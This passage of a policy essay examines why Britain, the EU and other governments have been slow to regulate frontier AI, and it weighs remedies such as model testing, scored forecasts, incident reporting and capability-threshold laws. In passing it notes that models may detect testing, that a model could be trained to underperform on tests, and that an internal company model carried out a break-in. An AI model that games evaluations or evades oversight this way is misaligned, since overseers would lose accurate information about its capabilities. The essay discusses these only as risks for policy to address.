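Ignorance of AI progress doesn't explain well why Labour has failed to pass the law it promised. Even AISI's first estimate of the trend in cyber tasks implied that models were improving quickly. Labour had made its promise before AISI published most of these findings, so ministers didn't need a new forecast to see the case for a law.

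Unlike supporters of AI rules in Congress, Labour also had the votes to pass them. Of the four parts of political will that Post and colleagues describe, it had enough decision makers but no agreed solution, and it never kept the problem near the top of its formal agenda. Its bill began with frontier models but grew to include copyright, which brought in a separate dispute with musicians, writers and publishers.

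Ministers also had to consider how the US government would react. Kyle's assurance that Trump wouldn't oppose the law suggests that some people worried he would, and Transformer interpreted AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" as mainly an attempt to please the new administration. Britain has also had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit, and each could set different priorities.

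AISI's testing has still helped companies strengthen their safeguards. When Burnham did turn to AI, he had advisers who had studied frontier models for three years, for which he credited Sunak. The United States gives AISI's American counterpart about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV. But California, which has no comparable institute, passed a binding law on frontier AI in 2025.

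AISI's good relations with companies may even have made a law seem less urgent. While companies let its staff test their models, ministers could get much of the information they wanted without requiring it by law. The report that Anthropic had withheld a model in September showed the weakness of this arrangement, since a company can stop cooperating just when the government has most reason to examine its newest model.

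## Have warnings changed what the EU and international bodies do?

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a binding law on frontier AI. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them if they don't. But the draft the Commission published in April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models.

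### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, explains why this approach didn't work for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. Product safety law starts from what a product is for, but a foundation model has countless purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw.

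OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the drafters could have known that such models were coming. They seem to have underestimated how general AI would become, more than how fast it would improve. They may also have believed that regulating uses would be enough, whatever the underlying model.

ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the AI Act, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). That account fits the European Parliament better than the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the Council's position, published on 6 December 2022, already had a section on general-purpose AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and 27 governments could hardly have negotiated a new section in that time.

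In an open letter in April 2023, a group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". All 12 were working on AI legislation, according to Inquirer News' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). They wrote that recent advances had made them "pause and reflect" on their work. They also described progress as "faster and more unpredictable" than expected, as The Next Web reports, which is something legislators rarely put in writing.

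The MEPs were also responding to the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. They agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, but not with its "more alarmist statements" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The letter came before Parliament's decision, but the MEPs gave the spread and rapid improvement of the technology as their reason for rethinking the Act, so they might have done much the same without the letter.

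The strongest opposition came late, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued against binding duties on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They said the risks lay in how people used AI, and they worried about holding back European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. As with the race against China, a government could hold this position while expecting very fast progress.

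The three governments didn't get their way, though the final rules were lighter than Parliament had wanted.

| Date | Step | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft | None |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | Some of the duties on high-risk systems, with details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Separate duties for foundation models |
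| December 2023 | The Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal | Basic duties for all developers, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" |
| August 2025 | The duties take effect | Binding, but without fines |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine | Enforceable |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). This standard rises as those models improve, so it doesn't depend on a forecast. But the Act also presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

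Faster progress makes a fixed threshold outdated sooner. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ calculations to train in 2024 would take about a ninth as many in 2026, well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model with that capability as a systemic risk, but only after someone has noticed it.

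One advantage of slow lawmaking was that the draft AI Act was still open when ChatGPT appeared, so Parliament could add to it. If the EU had passed the Act in the summer of 2022, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and restart the legislative process.

### What the Omnibus postponed

Companies began asking for more time before many of the duties took effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. One common argument was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) replied that industry, which helps write those standards, was mainly responsible for the delay.

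The Commission proposed a set of changes called the Digital Omnibus that November. It became law on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before most of the duties on high-risk uses were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

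The EU postponed rules that the Commission had drafted in 2021 but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators had added after underestimating these models. The many groups that signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* in defence of the Act believe the Omnibus is a mistake. They may be right, but the Omnibus isn't evidence that the EU expects frontier models to improve slowly.

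For frontier AI, the Act reached the third of the four stages of government response, a binding rule, before any catastrophe. This makes it the clearest example so far of pre-emptive AI policy. The fourth stage, enforcement, depends on staff as well as powers. Two days before its power to fine began, the EU was responding to AI risks with a new team of 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

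### "Already next year"

While legislators in Brussels were arguing over how much to delay, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was accused of expecting too much of AI. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU was negotiating its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

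She was talking about money rather than safety. The EU had designed its budget in 2019 and 2020, with 90% allocated in advance and less than 4% flexible. She wanted the next budget to let the EU respond faster to new technology and to emergencies such as floods. A budget like the current one suits a world that changes slowly, even if the people who run it expect rapid change.

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, reproduced in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says the Commission disclosed its sources only after a lengthy process. The sources were statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists called these "marketing statements" and complained that von der Leyen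 had repeated them without independent verification.

The Commission said it wasn't predicting human-level AI the following year. A spokesperson told RTÉ that it meant "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that officials should prepare for different scenarios rather than rely on old forecasts (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

Her exact words give the Commission some support. She said AI would "approach" human reasoning, whereas MLex summarized her as saying AI would reach it. But "approach" is too vague for anyone to prove her wrong, and it's a weak basis for moving a date by 24 years. The Commission's later explanation was also much more cautious than her speech.

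She was right that forecasts had moved earlier, as they had also done in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers. The Commission could have cited those surveys, whose respondents had much less to gain than the head of Nvidia, but it relied on three company leaders who all had a commercial reason to promise fast progress. The scientists had a good objection to her evidence, but their objection doesn't show that progress was slow.

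Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the critics, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation has shaped EU policy. They cite a plan in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the cost of the Commission's own AI tool, about €7 million over three years, and to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan's wording is better evidence of what the Commission expects than the spending, which could have other motives.

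The Commission proposed the Omnibus nine days after the scientists published their letter. The proposal would postpone some of the AI rules due in 2026, the year in which the Commission's president had said AI would approach human reasoning. These positions are consistent if the Commission saw fast progress mainly as a reason for Europe to catch up. It came to expect faster progress, and its policy moved towards investment and simpler rules.

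### Is Europe prepared for AGI?

Von der Leyen might have had better evidence if the EU had more of its own testers. Negele and colleagues note that Europe has no leading frontier AI company, so its policymakers often rely on outside sources and struggle to assess technical claims. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They conclude that Europe is underprepared for it on three criteria.

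Strategic awareness is a government's ability to follow what frontier models can do and what that means for jobs, security and foreign policy. The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, started with €46 million, less than half of AISI's initial £100 million. The Office also has less flexible pay, which makes it harder to hire engineers, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. France has grouped several existing bodies into a national AI institute, but Germany, the EU's most populous country, has no equivalent.

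Competitive positioning and leverage means having the resources to build advanced AI, or having something its developers need. Here Negele and colleagues found that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its start-ups attracted 6% of AI venture funding. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that position to bargain could provoke other governments.

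The last criterion is whether current strategies are robust, meaning that they have clear goals and enough money, fit together, and can change quickly if AI develops differently than planners assumed. Negele and colleagues think the EU's many AI programmes are too small and scattered. They want the Commission's president to ask someone with exceptional political authority for a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

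Their conclusion rests on a review of about 300 sources, nearly all in English, and on their own judgement of what counts as prepared. They don't set a score that a well-prepared government would reach. Most of the figures also measure Europe's ability to compete, which has little to do with its ability to prevent harm.

Britain has more people than the EU who can tell what a model is capable of, but unlike the EU, it has no law that lets them act on what they find. Negele and colleagues think the EU's staff shortage would be fairly easy to fix, because it comes from a lack of political will rather than a lack of talent.

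European specialists had already put enforcement first in a mid-2024 survey by Ojanen and colleagues. The survey was a policy Delphi, in which researchers question experts in successive rounds to bring out where they disagree. Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part. Five participants in each round were policymakers, and hardly any came from industry.

Of the 22 experts in the first round, 18 thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only two thought governments would soon severely restrict larger models for safety reasons. When asked in the second round what would keep the EU's rules up to date, the experts rated resources for enforcement above everything else, including a definition of AI that doesn't depend on any particular technology.

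The survey had so few respondents that the exact shares mean little. It also can't show whether they expected fast technology or slow government to be the cause, since either would leave regulators behind. But it shows that people close to EU policy, including some inside EU institutions, expected regulation to lag. One respondent pointed out that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed.

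### The United Nations and the US–China talks

Most of the same experts considered treaties or international bodies with real power over AI desirable by 2030, but only about a quarter thought them likely. The experts rated the United Nations well below other forums, partly because they doubted it could move fast enough.

Warnings about AI reached international politics in 2023. That September, von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to the European Parliament. VOV World reports that she also proposed a body like the UN's climate panel to assess AI's risks and benefits. Other people had made similar proposals, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member international scientific panel on AI.

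The General Assembly asked the panel for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, so the panel's 2026 report could only reach the first stage, attention. Such reports can still lead to government action. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later, though without binding limits on emissions.

The Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei on 23 September 2026. It has more power than the scientific panel because it can adopt resolutions that bind every member state. But a briefing also shows only that the Council is paying attention. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, including the United States, whose president had just told the UN that he opposed global control of AI.

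Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

The dialogue is also at the first stage, since neither government has published a text that would limit what its companies can do. The incident channel is a little more than talk, because if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain that the break-in was an accident. It wouldn't let either country check what the other was training, which is the harder part of any agreement to hold back. The next opportunity for a wider agreement is the G20, where Burnham hopes leaders will adopt his Manchester Compact.

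### African governments and other priorities

Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate and take no part in these talks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments present AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten countries and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union.

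All 13 countries' strategies put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria linked AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become a hub for the continent. Iluobe and Selvan rated six of the strategies low on safety and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, high. The safety content was mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cyber security and jobs. There was hardly anything in the strategies about loss of human oversight or the concentration of power in a few companies.

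A shortage of money is an obvious explanation. A government that can't supply reliable electricity or staff its clinics has good reason to put those first. Its ministers could know about a forecast of AGI by 2030, believe it, and still decide that other needs are more pressing. Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Iluobe and Selvan accept that this explains part of the pattern, but not all of it. They argue that some of the harms are already present, as when altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. They also think large technology companies influence which issues African governments treat as urgent. Near-term harms are also easier to act on because they have identifiable victims and fit into existing law.

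The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and public documents show what governments choose to emphasise rather than what ministers believe. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. The documents also don't show what these governments expect from AI or by when, so officials' expectations could still play some part.

Influence matters as well as money. A Zambian minister who became convinced that AGI was close could do little to prevent the largest risks, because Zambia can't order a company in California to delay a model. The minister might also become keener to adopt AI quickly, before the country fell further behind.

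## What helps officials respond sooner?

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that information can change what governments do. It reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the larger one, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter showed an example letter and explained how much such letters had increased tax payments in earlier trials.

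About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were using reminders. Attending raised that share by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about zero to 21 points.

Mayors who chose to attend may already have cared more about tax, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't. An invitation raised the use of reminders by only about four percentage points, and the researchers attributed that whole increase to the mayors who attended.

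In the other experiment, 764 officials guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then saw the result of a real trial. On average they revised their guesses about a third of the way towards the result, though roughly a quarter didn't change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger trials, but less than seemed statistically justified.

### Good news and bad news

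Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and assigned probabilities again.

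When the programme worked better than expected, the odds that a respondent gave the new results more weight than their earlier belief roughly doubled. But the difference was small and statistically unclear among people whose final answer lay between their earlier belief and the new result. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference between good and bad news among Brazilian officials. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, the biases they found would lead someone to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points instead of 4.1, and to be too confident in that estimate.

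If officials respond more to good news, a company's promise of economic growth might influence them more than a warning of equal quality. But the bias may reverse for people who are already worried. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises a study in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change responded more to unexpectedly bad news about temperatures. Legislators who disagree about AI could therefore disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

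Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 of their respondents to divide real money between two programmes and further research. Those who saw less precise results for one programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but with AI it could lead officials to fund more studies while the danger grows.

Reminder letters are easier to adopt than most AI regulation. They are cheap, they bring in money the mayor wants, and the mayor can order them without much opposition. Researchers had also tested them in several countries. A law licensing frontier models needs a legislative majority, imposes costs on powerful companies, and has no earlier trials to support it. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing beliefs may have less effect on expensive or politically sensitive policies. Their result is more encouraging for modest steps,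 such as hiring technical staff or creating a form for reporting incidents.

### Talks and briefings about AI

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether American state legislators respond to information about AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and the rest described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the emails describing the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that an ethical argument worked as well as an economic one, whatever the legislator's party. But engaging with an email shows attention at most, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone changed a vote.

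A survey at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 tested a longer and more alarming message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

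The researchers could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. People who knew little about the subject changed most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

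The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The audience survey had no control group, nobody checked whether the change lasted, and one of the researchers gave the talk. It is fair evidence that a talk can briefly change the views of interested newcomers, but it provides little evidence about officials.

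ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has taken a similar message directly to officials. Its *2025 Impact report* claims that in just over a year the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers and "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords. The report also credits the group's work for a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Andrea's version for an online forum, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, adds that the Canadian witnesses included two people from ControlAI. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed members of both parties and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to officials.

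This is a campaign group's account of its own success. It is good evidence that many legislators will listen to warnings about superintelligence and that some will publicly endorse them. It doesn't show how many of the 110 were already worried, or whether the debates would have happened anyway. American legislators have also raised such fears at meetings with no apparent connection to ControlAI. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min, one Republican at the House roundtable in April 2026 was concerned that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. Legislators who are concerned about AI can want quite different rules from one another.

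ControlAI could learn more by choosing at random which legislators on a list to brief first, then comparing what they say and sponsor with what the others do. The political scientist Adam Zelizer has run a similar experiment. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefed them on real bills, assigning the information at random. The same interview suggests that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so briefing a few respected members might influence many others.

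### Testing frontier models

Briefings are temporary, and the officials who attend them can later lose elections. Two American reports recommend more permanent arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, paid for it. Participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive but broadly agreed that uncertainty was a reason to prepare early. The other report, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster innovation, makes 23 recommendations for dealing with AI that automates AI research.

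Both want the government to have its own experts who can test frontier models. Independent tests give officials information from people who aren't selling the product. IFP would give AISI's American counterpart at least $84 million a year, about eight times its current budget, and let it report directly to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. IFP would also place government staff inside AI companies. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a similar budget, so the increase could attract support from both parties.

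AISI shows that a government can build this expertise, but ministers have received its findings for three years without passing a law. Testing can still fail if companies withhold models, models detect that they are being tested, or nobody has to act on the results. IFP's proposals would mainly help testers get access to models and get results to the right people.

### Forecasts that somebody scores

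Tests only measure current models, so officials drafting a law also need forecasts of the models that will exist when it takes effect. A standing forecasting unit could give ministers probabilities that specific events will happen by specific dates, and publish how accurate its past forecasts were.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For a single event it is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will reach a 40-hour time horizon by December, and another gives 30%. If it happens, they score 0.04 and 0.49. One result could be luck, but after 50 or 100 questions a minister would have a reasonable idea of which forecaster to trust.

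American intelligence agencies paid for a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which some people consistently predicted world events better than others. British officials launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Neither shows that scored forecasts make ministers act sooner. The closest proposal for AI is from Xavier, who wants public institutions to monitor continuously how long AI can work alone, which tools it can use and how reliable it is, and to review their rules every three or six months. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends observable "signposts" that would show when models are approaching a dangerous level.

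Even a well-run forecasting unit would have trouble with the forecasts that matter most. Questions that resolve within months are easy to score, but someone who predicts next quarter's test results well may still be unable to predict AGI. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their good records. A minister can also ignore the unit, though publishing its forecasts would make that more embarrassing later.

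### Reports from inside the companies

Forecasters and testers would both do better if companies had to tell them what was happening internally, because new models may now spend months inside a company before release.

American state laws cover only part of this. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require nothing specific about the automation of AI research. Neither would have made OpenAI disclose a recent break-in by one of its internal models. IFP recommends that Congress legislate, and thinks three existing bills would help:

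- The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or broken laws.

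IFP also wants companies to publish the difference in ability between their internal and public models, how often people check the AI's work, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. But it would keep this voluntary, which seems too weak, since companies have the most reason to withhold the figures that are alarming. Even METR's study of Anthropic depended on the company's consent. Requiring companies to report these figures confidentially to the government would inform officials while protecting trade secrets.

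Companies can fail to report an incident because they decide it doesn't count, or because they fear punishment. The Federation of American Scientists suggests secure channels that companies can use without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, and investigators learn about dangers before they cause a crash. But pilots have an unusually strong interest in safety, while an AI company that hides an incident may lose nothing. Leniency for companies that report probably has to be combined with heavy penalties for those that don't, and with protection for employees who reveal hidden incidents.

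### Rules that wait for a threshold

A legislature could also decide now what will happen if models become more dangerous later. Xavier calls for "if-then" triggers, under which stricter controls take effect automatically once certain capabilities or incidents appear. Such a law could work like this:

1. Legislators name the danger. Suppose they worry about AI that can carry out a month-long research project, about 160 hours of skilled work, because it might help build its own successor without supervision.
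2. They name the measurement: a time horizon at a 50% success rate on a secret set of research tasks.
3. They name the tester and give it a legal right to examine every frontier model, including those a company uses only internally.
4. They set the threshold below the dangerous level, since models keep improving between tests.
5. They write down the consequence. A company whose model crosses the threshold may not use it to develop another until inspectors have approved its security and its arrangements for human review.
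6. They say how a company can appeal, and when they will review the whole rule.

The threshold in the fourth step has to leave time for testing and compliance. Suppose testers examine each model every four months and a company needs two months to comply. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold just after a test, and the controls aren't working until six months later. To leave enough time, the threshold has to be about 88 hours if horizons double every seven months, or about 57 hours if they double every four months. Testing every month would raise these figures to about 119 and 95 hours. A threshold rule therefore still depends somewhat on a forecast, but frequent testing makes a mistake in the forecast matter less.

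People who disagree about timelines can both support this rule. Someone who expects such models next year expects its protection to start then, while someone who expects them in 2045 accepts the cost of testing but thinks companies will be free of the controls for almost two decades. The second person would refuse a limit that started today because they would expect to lose those decades of benefits. IFP also suggests that concrete thresholds might let the opposing camps compromise, because part of their dispute is about what will happen.

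The compromise doesn't resolve every disagreement. People who expect fast progress and want to beat China have the strongest reason to oppose the rule, because they think it will soon bind American companies. Those who think automated research is harmless won't want controls on it at any date.

IFP's own version is milder than the one above. AISI's American counterpart would write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government and companies to consider moving researchers and computing power from automating AI research to safety work or useful applications. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to this in advance. It prefers policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, are worthwhile even if the danger proves small, and don't penalise cautious companies. Guidelines easily meet those standards, but a government could ignore them when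 it needed them.

Automatic rules also have problems. Nobody has tested one on frontier AI, and the measurements may not be good enough. METR doesn't trust its own results above 16 hours, so a threshold of 57 hours would need a new set of much longer tasks. A company could train a model to do badly on the test, or the test could miss the ability that matters. A threshold can also become outdated, as the EU's fixed limit on training computation may. Companies have made if-then promises, but nobody can enforce them, which is an argument for putting them in law.

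### What if incentives are the obstacle?

One objection is that officials already know enough, and hold back because prevention wins few votes and organised companies oppose it. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators' agendas follow those of their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence. If the objection is right, a testing institute or forecasting unit would mostly leave officials better informed but no more likely to act.

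The objection that better information is wasted when incentives discourage action is partly right. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100. Forty legislators accept that AI is progressing dangerously fast, but incentives stop half of them from acting, so the bill gets 20 votes. Persuading the other 60 would bring it to only 50 if incentives still stopped half of all legislators. Removing the incentives without persuading anyone would bring it to 40. Doing both would bring it to 100, so better information is wasted only if nothing else changes.

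Some of the remedies also change officials' incentives. Voters can blame an official for ignoring a public test result or incident report. Under a threshold law, controls take effect unless opponents win a vote to stop them, so supporters don't have to win one after the danger appears. A president could still decline to enforce the law, but couldn't revoke it with a signature, the way Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

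Legislators would still have to pass the threshold law. That should be easiest while the threshold looks distant, because no company yet knows that it will be the first one the law affects. As models approach the threshold, the leading companies will have more reason to fight the law, and the people who expected slow progress will no longer think it has no downside for them.
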